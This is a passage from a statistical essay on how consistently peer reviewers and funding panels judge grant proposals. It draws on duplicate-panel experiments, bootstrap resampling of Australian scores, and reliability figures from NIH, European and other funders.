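The reviewers agree equally in every row of the .65 column, but a winner's chance of repeating the success falls from nearly three in four at the top to well under one in two at the bottom. This happens because a higher funding line leaves few proposals far above it. With the physicists' variances, 24% of all proposals have a consensus score at least 3.5 points above the line when half win, but only about 1% do when a tenth win. At that lower rate, most winners could easily have lost, and many proposals just below the line could have won.

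Harnad's figures suggest that the three NSF programmes funded around 40% of proposals. At that rate, about a third of the winners would have lost their grants with new reviewers, compared with 27% at the experiment's even split between funded and rejected proposals.

Reversals as a share of all proposals, by contrast, become less common as fewer proposals win. At a correlation of .65, they fall from 27% when half win to 19% when a fifth win and 11% when a tenth win, because more of the proposals are well below the funding line. A funder that supports one proposal in ten could report a reassuring reversal rate of 11% even though more than half of its winners would have lost. Reversal rates from funders with different success rates are therefore not directly comparable. Dividing each rate by the rate for a random draw makes the comparison fairer and gives 55%, 59% and 64%, so the "half" in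 "half luck" came partly from the even split between winners and losers.

Still, even in the most selective row, the decision is far from a lottery. At a correlation of .65 and a success rate of 10%, a winning proposal has a 43% chance of winning again with the other panel, more than four times its chance in a random draw, while a rejected proposal has only about a 6% chance.

Similar arithmetic applies to the harder question of whether the best work is selected, but it requires an assumption about validity, meaning how closely judgements track quality. Stephen Cole recalled a 1969 calculation by Stinchcombe and Ofshe, who assumed a validity of about .70 for judgements of journal articles and an acceptance rate of about 15%. Almost as many deserving papers would then be rejected as accepted, and the bell-curve model gives 48% rejected and 52% accepted. Cole thought that the real validity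 was much lower, in which case journals would reject more deserving papers than they accepted.

Luck can also increase without more disagreement if the proposals become more alike, as removing proposal C from the invented table showed. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) found this at a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviewers' ratings. Between the 2023 and 2025 meetings, the variance among ratings of the same paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. But the estimated variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49, as fewer papers got clearly high ratings and more got ratings near the acceptance threshold.

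For the 2027 meeting, Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a conference that accepted 32% of papers after about three reviews of each. A second run with new reviewers accepted only 47% of the papers accepted in the first, partly because the rating scale had just four levels. About a fifth of the papers had an average rating exactly at the acceptance cutoff, and the simulation chose among them at random. Real organisers would have to break such ties on other grounds.

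The 47% overstates the number of mistakes, for much the same reason that squaring the correlation overstates luck. In the same simulation, 58.5% of the accepted papers belonged in the top 32% by the reviewers' consensus, so 41.5% were mistakes. The second run accepted less than 58.5% of the first run's accepted papers because it made its own mistakes too.

### Resampling 2,705 Australian proposals

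Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, applied this reasoning to a whole funding round. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council gave them the panel members' scores for its 2009 project grants. After leaving out 278 applications to a special initiative, they had 2,705 proposals, of which 620 (23%) had won funding. Each of the 45 panels had seven to thirteen members and scored between 42 and 92 proposals. The council funded the proposals whose average score was above the funding line.

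Graves and colleagues had scores from only one set of panels, so they simulated others using a statistical method called the bootstrap. They drew scores at random from those the panel had given, replacing each one before the next draw. In a panel of nine, one member's score might count twice and another's not at all. Each new selection gave the proposals slightly different averages and therefore different ranks. Repeating the draw many times produced a range of ranks for each proposal, and the researchers sorted the proposals by whether that range crossed the funding line.

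| Range of ranks | Proposals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Always above the line ("always funded") | 255 | 9% |
| Crosses the line ("sometimes funded") | 788 | 29% |
| Always below the line ("never funded") | 1,662 | 61% |

The middle group contained 365 of the 620 winners (59%) and 423 of the 2,085 losing proposals. Consistency varied widely between panels. In the least consistent panel, only one proposal was always above the line, and another ranked anywhere from fifth best to last. Larger simulated panels left fewer proposals in the middle group.

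Graves and colleagues classified each proposal by its best and worst rank across all the draws, so a winner that lost in a handful of them counts as "sometimes funded" along with one that lost in half. More draws would tend to move more proposals into that group. The 59% is therefore not the share of winners that would lose if the council ran the competition again, and in this respect the method exaggerates the role of chance.

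A second problem, probably more serious, works in the opposite direction. Resampling treats the members' scores as independent opinions, but they weren't. Two spokespeople for each proposal tended to lead the panel's discussion. Graves and colleagues assumed from their own experience that the other members spent about 20 minutes reading each proposal, and thought that most were glad to hear the spokespeople's views. If a spokesperson persuades the panel, all the scores rise together, and redrawing from those scores can't show how the panel would have scored the proposal with a different spokesperson. Six proposals each received the same score from every member of one panel. Redrawing identical scores always produces the same average, so all six counted as certain winners, although nobody knows whether another panel would have been unanimous about them.

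A formula in Arbuzov's paper shows how large the effect could be. Suppose nine members' errors have a correlation of .5 after they have talked. The variance of their average error is then .5 + .5/9, or about .56 times the variance of one member's error. Resampling detects only the part that comes from the members' remaining differences, .5/9 or about .06, and misses the other nine-tenths. Patat refused to resample the grades that ESO's referees gave after their meetings because once a panel has talked, nobody can reconstruct what two halves of it would have decided separately.

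Graves and colleagues accepted that the scores were unlikely to be independent, but they had no data to measure the dependence. They expected two real panels to differ more than their simulated ones did. To test this, they proposed giving the same proposals to two independent panels without telling either panel whether its scores would decide the funding.

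## How often do two panels choose the same proposals?

Graves and colleagues could only guess how much two real panels would differ. A trial published in 2016 measured the difference for another scheme run by the same Australian council, its fellowships for early-career researchers. For the trial, 60 applications were entered twice, so that two independent panels of four reviewers considered each one. Both panels were awarding fellowships as normal, and their members did not know which applications belonged to the experiment or whether they were reading the original or the duplicate. They therefore had no reason to take any application less seriously, whereas the second set of NSF reviewers in 1981 might have done so.

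Both panels chose 23% of the 60 applications and rejected 60%. Only one panel chose the other 17%, or ten applications. The panels therefore agreed on 83% of the applications, and about three-quarters of those chosen by one panel were also chosen by the other.

Some of that agreement would have happened anyway. On average, each panel funded about 32% of the applications. If both panels had drawn their winners at random at that rate, 10% of the applications would have won twice and 47% would have lost twice, which makes 57% agreement with no reading at all. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which measures how far the judges got from chance agreement towards full agreement:

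kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is 0 when judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the fellowship panels it is about .62. The researchers reported a chance-adjusted agreement of .75, but kappa can't be that high with these shares, so they presumably used a different correction. In the 1981 experiment, where half of the proposals won and 25–30% were reversals, kappa was between .40 and .50.

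Under the bell-curve model, the fellowship result implies a correlation of about .83 between the two panels' scores, compared with .60 to .66 in 1981. If panels of four reviewers scoring independently produced this correlation, a single reviewer's score would have a reliability of about .55, well above any of the NSF figures. The researchers suggested that the type of application, the make-up of the panels or the applicants themselves might explain the high agreement. Fellowship decisions depend largely on the applicant, and reviewers may agree more easily about a publication record than about a research plan. But the sample was only 60 applications, so the margin of error around the 83% agreement runs from 73% to 92%. Panels with a correlation of .65 would agree on about 76% of decisions at this success rate, so the fellowship panels may have been no more consistent than NSF's reviewers.

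### The same proposals at two Canadian funders

Hodgson (1997), in *How reliable is peer review?*, compared two committees' verdicts on the same 248 proposals for heart and stroke research. Scientists had submitted each proposal to two large Canadian funders with similar review procedures, so both reviews were real. Herbert, Graves and colleagues (2015), in *Using simplified peer review processes to fund research*, put the disagreement over funding at 27%.

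Graves and colleagues report that kappa was .29 when Hodgson compared the committees' rankings of the proposals and .44 when he sorted the proposals into two groups, clearly fundable and not clearly fundable. Finer categories give committees more ways to disagree, many of which would not affect whether a proposal is funded. If the 27% disagreement rate refers to the two-group sorting, chance agreement must have been about 52%, and the result is very close to that of the 1981 experiment.

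Unlike two panels at one funder, two funders may have different priorities, and some of the 27% could reflect those priorities rather than the choice of reviewers. But the same specialist may have advised both committees on some proposals, which would have raised agreement.

Two panels at the Academy of Finland agreed on 65–69% of 65 proposals, slightly less than the Canadian committees. ESO had no second panel for its telescope time proposals, so Patat simulated pairs of six-member panels from the grades that referees gave before meeting. Two such panels shared 55% of their top quarter, with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, compared with 25% expected by chance. The average correlation between panels was .62, almost exactly what the Spearman-Brown formula predicts for six referees whose individual grades correlate at .22.

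### Shadow panels in the Netherlands

The Dutch Research Council (NWO) duplicated eight whole panels in 2018, mainly to find out whether reviewers need the proposal at all. *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?* (Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2024) analyses the results. The experiment covered the 182 social science and humanities applications to Vidi, a competition that offers €800,000 to individual researchers early in their careers. In the first round, two of 58 regular panelists scored each application to help decide which ones went further. NWO also assigned each application to two of 41 "shadow" panelists from its advisory board, who were matched by expertise in the same way but whose scores had no effect on the outcome.

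Twenty of the shadow panelists received the full application. The other 21, chosen at random within each panel, received the applicant's CV and a one-paragraph summary of the research. Simsek and colleagues reasoned that if reviewers can learn something about quality from the full text, two people who have both read it should agree more than a pair in which only one has.

Each comparison checked whether a shadow panelist and a regular panelist who had scored the same two applications preferred the same one. Random scoring would produce a match half the time. The table gives the share of matches, from 722 comparisons in all.

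| Score | Both had the full proposal | Only one had it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 58.9% | 55.2% |
| Applicant's CV | 59.7% | 62.0% |
| Proposed research | 53.4% | 50.1% |
| Usefulness to society and the economy | 52.6% | 53.0% |

These percentages look low next to the others, but they describe single panelists ordering pairs of applications, not panels deciding whom to fund. For scores that follow a bell curve, a standard formula converts them to correlations:

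correlation = sin(π/2 × (2 × share of matches − 1))

A share of 58.9% corresponds to a correlation of about .28, similar to the .22 between single referees at ESO and within the range of .18 to .37 for single NSF reviewers. Averaging two panelists' scores would raise it to about .44. Stafford describes the Dutch finding as better-than-chance agreement between two panels, but the published figures are for individuals, and whole panels would probably have agreed more.

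Two specialists who had both read the full plans agreed on which proposed research was better 53.4% of the time, which converts to a correlation of only .11. For the CVs, the correlation was about .30. Simsek and colleagues broke ties at random, which lowers all these figures. Their other measure, the average gap between two panelists' standardised scores, implies correlations of roughly .2 for the research and .5 for the CV. By both measures, the panelists agreed more about the applicant than about the proposed research, which fits the high agreement between the Australian fellowship panels.

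Withholding the full proposal from one panelist made no detectable difference to agreement. Overall agreement was 3.7 points lower in that condition, but when Simsek and colleagues repeatedly reshuffled the shadow panelists between the two conditions, differences at least that large occurred 43% of the time. The average gap between scores was slightly smaller when only one panelist had read the proposal. They concluded that a funder could make a similar first selection from CVs and summaries alone.

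The researchers acknowledge that the experiment was too small to show that the text has no effect. The 3.7-point difference has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Agreement between two full readers was only nine points above chance, so most of that excess could have come from the text. The researchers also note that shadow panelists may have been less careful, although their scores showed no systematic difference, and that the CV may count for more in a competition for individuals than in one for teams. The experiment covered only the first scoring, before outside experts reviewed the remaining applications. The full text might matter more in that later review, though most applicants never reach it.

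### Comparing the full review with a simpler one

Other researchers have changed the procedure along with the reviewers, usually to test whether a cheaper review would select the same projects. Their results therefore mix the effect of new reviewers with the effect of a new method. At McGill University's health research institute, for example, an 11-member committee and a pair of independent reviewers judged the same 32 proposals, and Graves and colleagues describe the agreement as poor. At Germany's Volkswagen Foundation, applicants who reviewed one another's proposals chose ten proposals and a conventional process chose eleven. *Applicants as reviewers* (2026) reports that only three were chosen by both.

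Herbert and colleagues asked Australian scientists for copies of the project grant proposals they had submitted to the national council in 2013, and received 72, half in basic science and half in public health. In the official process, outside reviewers scored proposals of around 100 pages, the council normally dropped the lowest third, and 12-member panels spent a week discussing and scoring the rest. Herbert and colleagues tried two cheaper methods:

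- Seven reviewers met for a day and a half and read only the nine-page research plan and a short track record for each investigator. They funded a proposal if at least half of them voted "definitely fund".
- Two reviewers worked separately, as they would for a journal, and saw the plan but no track record. Both had to vote "definitely fund".

The official panels funded 15 of the 72 proposals. The seven-member panels funded 17, including six of those 15, and agreed with the official decision on 72% of the proposals. The pairs of reviewers funded only six, including one that the official panels funded, yet they agreed with the official decision on 74%. Herbert and colleagues called the agreement reasonable and estimated that the simpler methods would save 2.1 to 4.9 million Australian dollars a year.

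The raw percentages make both methods look much better than they were. The pairs' 74% agreement with the official decisions was no better than chance. If the official panels had drawn 15 winners at random and the pairs had drawn six, the expected agreement would also have been 74%, with one or two winners in common. The seven-member panels' 72% agreement was higher than the 65% expected by chance, but its margin of error, from 61% to 82%, includes 65%.

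In public health, the pairs and the official panels agreed on 30 of 36 proposals, or 83%, the same rate as in the fellowship trial. But all 30 were proposals that both rejected. The official panels funded four proposals, and the pairs funded two others. Rejecting all 36 unread would have matched the official panels' decisions on 32 of them, or 89%. When most proposals are rejected, raw agreement mainly counts shared rejections, and two panels can share many of those without having similar opinions of the proposals.

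Herbert and colleagues accepted that the official process was not a gold standard, and said they were looking for an equally imperfect system at a lower price. That is a sensible aim, but testing whether a cheaper system is equally imperfect would require a second official panel, to measure how often two official panels disagree. As a rough estimate from the model, two comparable panels with a success rate of 20% and a correlation of .65 would disagree about 19% of proposals. The seven-member panels disagreed with the official process about 28%, so they were probably less consistent with it than a second official panel would have been, although a sample of 72 is too small to be sure.

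They also compared their results with a standard of 75% from an earlier survey of Australian researchers. Given a panel that funded 20 of 100 proposals, the median respondent said that a second panel should choose 15 of the same 20. But if two panels share 15 of 20 winners, they disagree about only ten of the 100 proposals, so their raw agreement is 90%. On the survey's measure, the seven-member panels scored 40% (six of the 15 official winners) and the pairs scored 7%, so neither method was close to the standard.

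For two panels to share 15 of 20 winners, the correlation between them would have to be about .90. If reviewers agreed as little as the NSF physicists did, reaching that correlation would take about 18 independent reviews of every proposal. *Can't We Do Better?* (2023) reports a later survey in which more than half of the researchers predicted that the second panel would reject at least half of the first panel's winners. They were about right, since the second panel would reject 47% at a correlation of .65.

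### When the two methods share reviewers

The Swiss National Science Foundation compared two ways of judging 134 applications, nearly all for postdoctoral fellowships abroad, and the results looked much more consistent than the Australian ones (Bieri, Roser and colleagues, 2021, *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*). In the official method, two panel members scored each application. The foundation funded those with the best scores and rejected those with the worst without discussion, and the panel met to decide on the rest. The alternative method had no meeting and ranked the applications by the average of the same two scores and a third from an outside expert. Each method selected 72 applications for funding.

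The two methods gave the same decision on 80.6% of the applications, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Leaving out the third expert raised agreement to 86.6%. Bieri and colleagues called the 80.6% agreement "remarkable" because independent panels in earlier experiments had agreed on 65–83% of decisions. But they acknowledged that their two methods were not independent, so the comparison with those experiments is unreliable.

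Sharing two scores out of three greatly increases the agreement between two rankings. If the scores were pure noise and reviewers agreed only by chance, the average of two scores would still have a correlation of .82 with the average of those two and a third, because most of the same numbers go into both. If half of the applications won, rankings based on these two averages would agree on 80% of decisions. The Swiss reviewers surely agreed more than chance would produce, but an agreement of 80.6% between the rankings is not evidence that they did.

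The panel did not discuss half of the applications (67). The official method decided these on the two shared scores, so an alternative that used only those scores was bound to agree on nearly all of them, and it agreed on all 67. Adding the third expert's score changed two of the alternative's decisions. Of the 67 applications that the panel did discuss, the official decision matched the three-score ranking for only 64.2%. Both methods drew randomly among applications with similar scores, which may have caused a few of the differences. The comparison is better evidence of what the meetings changed than of how consistent panels are. The meetings accounted for about 55% of the cost of reviewing.

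### The results side by side

Two panels can agree on a high percentage of proposals by chance. Two lotteries that each funded a tenth of the proposals would agree, on average, on whether to fund 82% of them. Yet judgements of whether panels agree enough have often relied on raw percentages. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding, 2018) reports that the researchers behind the 1981 and 1997 comparisons considered 75% and 73% satisfactory, while the peer-review researcher Bornmann gave 80–90% as the usual expectation, a range that includes the lotteries' 82%.

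The table therefore includes the agreement expected by chance. "Winners chosen again" is the share of the first or official panel's winners that the other judges also chose. Where the two panels had equal standing, it is an average. Where two success rates appear, the official one comes first.

| Comparison | Proposals | Success rate | Agreement | Expected by chance | Winners chosen again | Kappa |
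|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, 1981 | 150 | 50% | 70–75% | 50% | 70–75% | .40–.50 |
| Two Canadian funders, 1997 | 248 | not reported | 73% | about 52% | not reported | .44 |
| Australian fellowships, 2016 | 60 | 32% | 83% | 57% | 74% | .62 |
| Patat, simulated panels of six | – | 25% (top quarter) | 78% | 63% | 55% | .40 |
| Simsek and colleagues, single panelists | 182 | – | 59% of pairs | 50% of pairs | – | .18 |
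| Herbert and colleagues, seven reviewers | 72 | 21%, 24% | 72% | 65% | 40% | .20 |
| Herbert and colleagues, two reviewers | 72 | 21%, 8% | 74% | 74% | 7% | −.03 |
| Bieri and colleagues, all applications (shared scores) | 134 | 54% | 81% | 50% | 82% | .61 |
| Bieri and colleagues, discussed applications only (shared scores) | 67 | 52% | 64% | 50% | 66% | .28 |

(For the Dutch panelists, the last column applies the kappa formula to the ordering of pairs.)

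Only the first three rows compare separate groups of reviewers who judged the same proposals by much the same method. Their raw agreement was between 70% and 83%, and their kappas were between 0.40 and 0.62, which means they got 40% to 62% of the way from chance to full agreement. The two simpler Australian methods had raw agreement in the same range but much lower kappas.

None of those three comparisons involved a very selective funder. The lowest known success rate among them was 32%, for the fellowship panels, whereas the Australian council funded only 16.9% of its project grant proposals in 2013. Estimates for competitions that selective still depend on the model.

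## How far do individual reviewers agree about one proposal?

All of the model's estimates depend on the reliability of a single reviewer's score (the ICC). Published figures range from zero to about .4. Much of that range comes from differences in which proposals the researchers were able to study. The lowest figure is one of the best known.

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated NIH's review process with 43 experienced reviewers and 25 real applications for cancer research. The reviewers followed NIH's instructions and gave 83 overall scores, about 3.3 per application. The intraclass correlation was zero, with a 95% interval from 0 to .14. Even if it were .14, the average of three scores would have a reliability of only .33.

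The team also counted the strengths and weaknesses in the written critiques and found no agreement there either. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), a university news release, quotes Pier as saying that each reviewer was internally very consistent. But the same number of weaknesses could go with a good score from one reviewer and a poor score from another. Counting gives a fatal design flaw the same weight as a missing reference, so it may exaggerate this inconsistency. Still, the finding raises the possibility that two reviewers notice the same faults but score the application differently.

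Pier and colleagues concluded that the result of a review seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research, but said they could not tell whether this would hold for a full pool of applications. NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications in the experiment, some at the first attempt and others after revision. Erosheva and colleagues quote a less cautious 2020 article, which cites the experiment as support for "complete arbitrariness" in peer review.

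### Does a narrow range explain the zero?

Leaving weak proposals out of a sample lowers the ICC, an effect called range restriction. To see how large this effect could be, Erosheva and colleagues used two sets of real scores that covered the full range of submissions, from best to worst. One came from the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS), which runs reviews for research funders, and contained 72 biomedical applications with three reviewers each. The other was a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications from 2014–2016, most with three preliminary scores.

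Across the full range, the ICC was .37 for AIBS and .34 for NIH, close to the .33 for NSF's solid-state physicists in 1981. The average of three scores had a reliability of .64 for AIBS and .61 for NIH. Erosheva and colleagues ranked the applications by average score and recalculated the ICC for only the best ones. In both datasets it stayed at or near zero until they had included about 70% of the applications. When they started from the worst instead, it began to rise once they had included 40–45%. The reviewers and their scores were the same throughout, so an ICC of zero among strong applications doesn't show that reviewers can't tell good applications from bad ones.

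They also pointed out that small studies can produce a zero by accident. If the proposals' average scores happen to vary less than expected from chance alone, subtracting the expected chance variation gives a negative estimate of the variance between proposals, which standard software reports as zero. With 25 applications and 83 scores, this would happen about one time in five if the true ICC were .1, and about one time in twenty if it were .2.

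The demonstration with real data, however, overstates the effect of a narrow range. Erosheva and colleagues ranked the applications by the same scores that they then used to calculate the ICC. Three lucky scores could put an application in the top group, and unlucky scores could keep one out. The ranking therefore removed much of the luck along with the differences in quality, and the average scores of the remaining applications varied less than luck alone would have made them vary. In Pier's experiment, NIH's own reviewers had picked the winners years earlier, so the selection didn't affect the luck in the 43 new reviewers' scores.

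Suppose the ICC across all applications is .34 in the bell-curve model. If the same three scores are used both to select the top half and to measure agreement, the estimated ICC for that half is zero. If three other reviewers make the selection, it is about .24. Erosheva and colleagues place Pier's applications in roughly the top 18%. If three other reviewers selected that group, its ICC would be .21, and even if the selection perfectly matched the consensus score, it would be .10.

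A narrow range should therefore have cut the ICC to between .10 and .21. Chance in a small study could account for the rest of the drop, more easily if the expected value was .10 than if it was .21. Pier's result is weak evidence about how reviewers judge applications in general, but better evidence that they agree very little about applications that are already strong.

Erosheva and colleagues argue that only the full-range figure is meaningful, because NIH tells reviewers to score each application against everything that might be submitted. Reviewers may concentrate on identifying weak applications and not try to distinguish finely among the best. That is a fair defence of the reviewers, but a funder that can support one application in five still has to make those distinctions. Erosheva and colleagues doubt that the present system is the best way to make them.

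They call a reliability of .61 "good", following a rule of thumb that Cicchetti proposed for psychological tests. But with that reliability and a success rate of 20%, about half of the winning proposals would be rejected by a new set of reviewers.

### Forty-eight applications and 412 reviewers

A larger experiment had a wider range of applications and far more reviewers for each one, about 26, so accidental zeros aren't a problem. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, analysed scores from 412 scientists who had each reviewed three of 48 NIH applications. For overall impact, the average of three scores had a reliability of .2, which implies an ICC of about .08. Reaching a reliability of .5 would take 12 reviewers.

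All 48 applications came from projects that NIH eventually funded. *Little race or gender bias in an experiment of initial review*, the report of the original experiment by Forscher, Cox and colleagues, explains that NIH releases information only about funded projects. Half of the applications had been funded at the first attempt, with an average final score of 1.9. The abstract describes the other half as unfunded, which suggests a broader mixture, but these were the original, rejected versions of applications that were funded after revision. Their average score had been 3.9, excluding four that the panel had not discussed.

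The team deliberately maximised the gap between the two halves, which should have made agreement easier. But every project in the sample eventually won funding, so there were no hopeless applications. The original two-point gap must also have been partly luck. An application that scored badly and later succeeded may have had unusually harsh reviewers the first time, and new reviewers would then see a smaller difference.

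Even so, when planning the study, the researchers had assumed a correlation of .4 between two scores for the same application, about five times what they found. The result weakens the argument that reviewers appear to disagree only because researchers give them nearly identical applications. It does not contradict the correlation of .34 across NIH's full range of applications, since the two samples differ so much in the weak applications they include.

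The experiment's conditions may have lowered agreement too. The scientists knew they were taking part in a study, and 42% had never served on an NIH panel. The researchers also replaced the applicants' names with invented ones and did not assign reviewers to applicants they knew. Real reviewers may agree partly because they share an opinion of a well-known applicant. But everyone in the experiment acted as the main reviewer of each application they were given, which the researchers thought might make them more careful, and therefore more likely to agree, than reviewers at NIH.

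Reviewers agreed most about the applicant. The average of three reviewers' scores for the investigator had a reliability of .29, or .35 if differences in how harshly reviewers score overall don't count as error. For the significance of the research, it would take 17 to 21 reviewers for the average score to reach a reliability of .5. The Dutch panelists had also agreed more about CVs than about research plans. Forscher and colleagues suggested that counting publications and past grants is easier than judging an idea, and warned that such counts can be reliable without being valid.

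They also checked whether reviewers used similar language, by counting words in nine categories such as praise, criticism and ability. Each reviewer's language was similar across applications, but different reviewers of the same application did not use similar language. Any of these counts would need at least 86 reviewers to reach a reliability of .5. The researchers accepted that such counts ignore context, so the results are better evidence of writing habits than of opinions.

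### What funders' own records show

Funders' records contain far more reviews, and the reviewers knew that money depended on their scores. The table compares the main datasets with the two experiments. Erosheva and colleagues collected the Australian and Austrian figures from studies by Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond and by Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel. The Norwegian figures come from *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026). The last column gives the typical number of reviewers in brackets.

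| Data | Proposals | Range | One score (ICC) | Average of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pier and colleagues | 25 | all eventually funded | 0 | 0 (3) |
| Forscher and colleagues | 48 | all eventually funded, half in an earlier version | .08 | .20 (3) |
| Australian Research Council | 2,331 | top 78% | .15–.17 | .44–.46 (4) |
| Four Norwegian funders | 24,690 | all with at least two comparable reviews | .18–.29 | .50–.65 (3–5) |
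| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329 | full | .26 | .50 (3) |
| NIH | 2,076 | full | .34 | .61 (3) |
| AIBS | 72 | full | .37 | .64 (3) |
| EU individual fellowships | 43,250 | full | about .38 (calculated below) | about .65 (3) |

The Australian council removed the weakest 22% of proposals before seeking outside reviews. If that first cut had perfectly matched the consensus, it would have lowered an ICC as high as Austria's .26 to about .17. A less accurate cut would have lowered it less. The Australian reviewers may therefore have agreed nearly as well as the Austrian ones. Even so, Marsh and colleagues later called low agreement the "most basic, broadly supported, and damning" criticism of grant review.

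For single scores, Austrian reviewers are about as consistent as NSF's, at .26 compared with .18–.37. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* makes the Austrian reviewers look much more consistent because it compares the figures for their averaged scores, .38–.55, with NSF's figures for single scores.

In the Austrian data, reliability varied most with the field of research. Hesselberg and colleagues report that it was higher in the humanities than in the biosciences. Grant size had little effect, and the applicant's gender and age and the reviewer's gender had none. Reliability showed no trend between 1999 and 2009.

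Norway seems to show the opposite pattern, with most disagreement in the humanities and least in mathematics and the natural sciences. Part of the contradiction may come from the measure. Hesselberg and colleagues mainly studied how far each score was from the average for its application. That distance was .57 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Scores can be close together and still be unreliable. Of the four funders, the Foundation Dam, a health charity, had the scores closest to their applications' averages but the lowest ICC (.18). Its reviewers gave nearly every application a similar score, so even small disagreements could change the ranking. If applications in the humanities differ more from one another, their reviewers can disagree by more points and still rank them more consistently. The Norwegian result also comes almost entirely from one funder, the Research Council of Norway.

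*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of earlier European Union fellowships and training networks, reported "overall high agreement" between reviewers and linked it partly to the high quality of the proposals. If nearly all the proposals are good, reviewers will give similar scores even if they disagree about which are best.

Seeber, Vlegels and colleagues, in *Does reviewing experience reduce disagreement in proposals evaluation?*, studied about 158,000 reviews of over 52,000 proposals submitted to the successors of those schemes from 2014 to 2018. They too measured distance from the average rather than reliability. In the largest scheme, individual fellowships, a score was typically 7.4 points from its proposal's average on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores as a whole had a standard deviation of about 15. These figures imply an ICC of about .38, similar to NIH's.

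Experience brought reviewers closer together, but only experience of the same scheme. In the fellowship scheme, a reviewer who had assessed 50 proposals in earlier rounds scored about 0.85 points closer to the average than a newcomer, or 11% of the typical distance from the average. Past work on the other schemes made no detectable difference. A smaller European programme showed no effect of experience, but its reviewers had assessed only one earlier proposal on average.

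In the fellowship scheme, disagreement rose slightly as the number of proposals a reviewer read in the current round increased to about eight, and then fell. A reviewer with 28 proposals disagreed roughly 15% less than one with 18. Seeber and colleagues suggest that a heavier load leaves less time for each proposal but allows many more comparisons. They cite an Australian trial in which reliability rose substantially when reviewers read a series of proposals and scored each one against the next.

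Experience still explains only a small part of the disagreement. Scores in the social sciences and humanities were 2.2 points further from the average than in chemistry, a larger difference than experience with 50 earlier proposals made. All the measured characteristics together accounted for about 2% of the variation in how far scores were from the average. Experienced reviewers may also have learned to predict their colleagues' scores or to avoid extreme ones, which would bring their scores closer to the average without making them better judges.

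The Norwegian effects were small too. Reviewers of similar age or the same gender disagreed 1–2% less, and those required to review in depth disagreed 6% less. Disagreement fell by about 12% over ten years. Specialists chosen for their knowledge of the topic disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted the opposite.

### Do reviewers agree more about weak proposals?

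Cicchetti concluded that reviewers of grant proposals agree much more about which ones don't deserve support than about which ones do. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports an example in which an application counted as fundable if it scored better than 2.0 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33–35% of the top ones.

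Random verdicts could produce much the same pattern. If two reviewers each picked a fifth of the applications at random as fundable, each would reject 80% of the applications the other rejected but accept only 20% of those the other accepted. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, the share of applications that reviewers consider fundable.

If the reported percentages show how often one reviewer agreed with the other's verdict, they imply that reviewers found about 22% of the applications fundable. By chance alone, reviewers would then agree on 78% of rejections and 22% of acceptances. The observed figures, about 82% and 34%, are both roughly 15% of the way from chance to full agreement.

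When reviewers are equally strict and have only two possible verdicts, agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa) is always the same for acceptances and rejections, because every split decision counts as one disagreement about acceptance and one about rejection. The two Australian fellowship panels, for example, repeated 88% of each other's rejections and 74% of each other's selections, but kappa was .62 for both. Higher raw agreement on rejections is therefore not evidence that weak work is easier to recognise.

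A fairer test compares groups of equal size. In Patat's telescope data, agreement was only slightly higher for the bottom quarter of requests than for the top quarter. The study of reviewer expertise found that reviewers' scores differed more for the poorer applications. But reviewers had much more room to disagree about those applications, which covered three points of the scale, than about the fundable ones, which covered less than one.

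There is better evidence for a related claim, that reviewers rank weak proposals more consistently than strong ones. In the AIBS and NIH data, Erosheva and colleagues found that the ICC rose above zero with a smaller share of the applications when they started from the worst than when they started from the best. Their method lowered the estimates at both ends, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. Average scores were more spread out at the weak end, either because bad applications vary more or because reviewers put more effort into identifying the worst. At a 20% success rate, however, most of these distinctions are between applications that would be rejected anyway.

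## Why do qualified reviewers disagree?

Two competent reviewers can score the same proposal differently for several reasons, and each would leave a different pattern in the data. For each reason, the table gives the pattern to expect if it caused most of the disagreement.

| Reason | What to expect |
|---|---|
| Reviewers use the scale differently | Correcting for each reviewer's habits removes most of the disagreement |
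| They weigh criteria differently | They notice the same strengths and faults but reach different scores |
| They know different things | Scores change with the reviewer's distance from the topic, and specialists agree more than outsiders |
| The field has no settled view | Careful specialists disagree too, especially about novel work |
| They are careless | The same reviewer would give a different score on a second reading |

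All five can be true at once, so what matters is how much each contributes.

### Harsh and generous reviewers

A seed-grant competition at an American medical school provides unusually good data on how harshly reviewers score. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues had 142 of the school's researchers each score 15 of 150 proposals for research on hormone-related disease. The proposals were about six pages long and did not name the applicant. Reviewers worked alone and scored the likely impact from 1 to 10. Because the organisers assigned proposals at random, a reviewer who gave low scores was probably harsh and had not just been assigned weaker proposals.

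Differences between proposals explained 26% of the variation in the 2,130 scores, and differences between reviewers explained 19%. Both figures are inflated by chance, since random scores would produce about 7% in each case. After correcting for this, about 20% of the variation comes from the proposals and 13% from reviewers' general harshness or generosity. The other two-thirds comes from reviewers' reactions to particular proposals, so general harshness or generosity accounts for only about a sixth of the disagreement.

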